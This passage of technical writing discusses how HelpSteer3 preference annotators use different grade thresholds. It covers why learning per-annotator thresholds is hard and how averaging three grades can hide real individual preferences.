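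Different annotators use different thresholds between grades. In the HelpSteer3 data, the annotators' averaged answers for general, science and coding prompts cluster around "better" for one response or the other, while those for multilingual prompts cluster around "equal". Different companies supplied the two groups of annotators, and Wang and colleagues suspect that one company trained its annotators to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, which would make the responses more alike.

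The grades alone can't show which explanation is right, as with the hotel guest who calls most rooms "good". Finding out would require both groups to grade some of the same pairs.

Learning separate thresholds for each person would also be hard. A six-grade scale with symmetric thresholds has two free thresholds per person, or 12,800 for 6,400 annotators. Each person contributed about 19 to 32 answers on average to the final data, roughly as many as a wearer gave in the exoskeleton study, where the researchers fixed the thresholds in advance. A prior that keeps each person's thresholds near the group average would help. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier work by Cohn and Specia (2013) that used GPs to model annotator bias in judgements of translation quality.

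The HelpSteer data sets instead average the three most similar answers and round the result. If two people find response A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the pair counts as equal, just as it would if nobody saw a difference. A label close to 0.5 would be reasonable for this pair under Liu and colleagues' reading of grades as population shares, but wrong for a system that serves one person, because each of the three had a preference.
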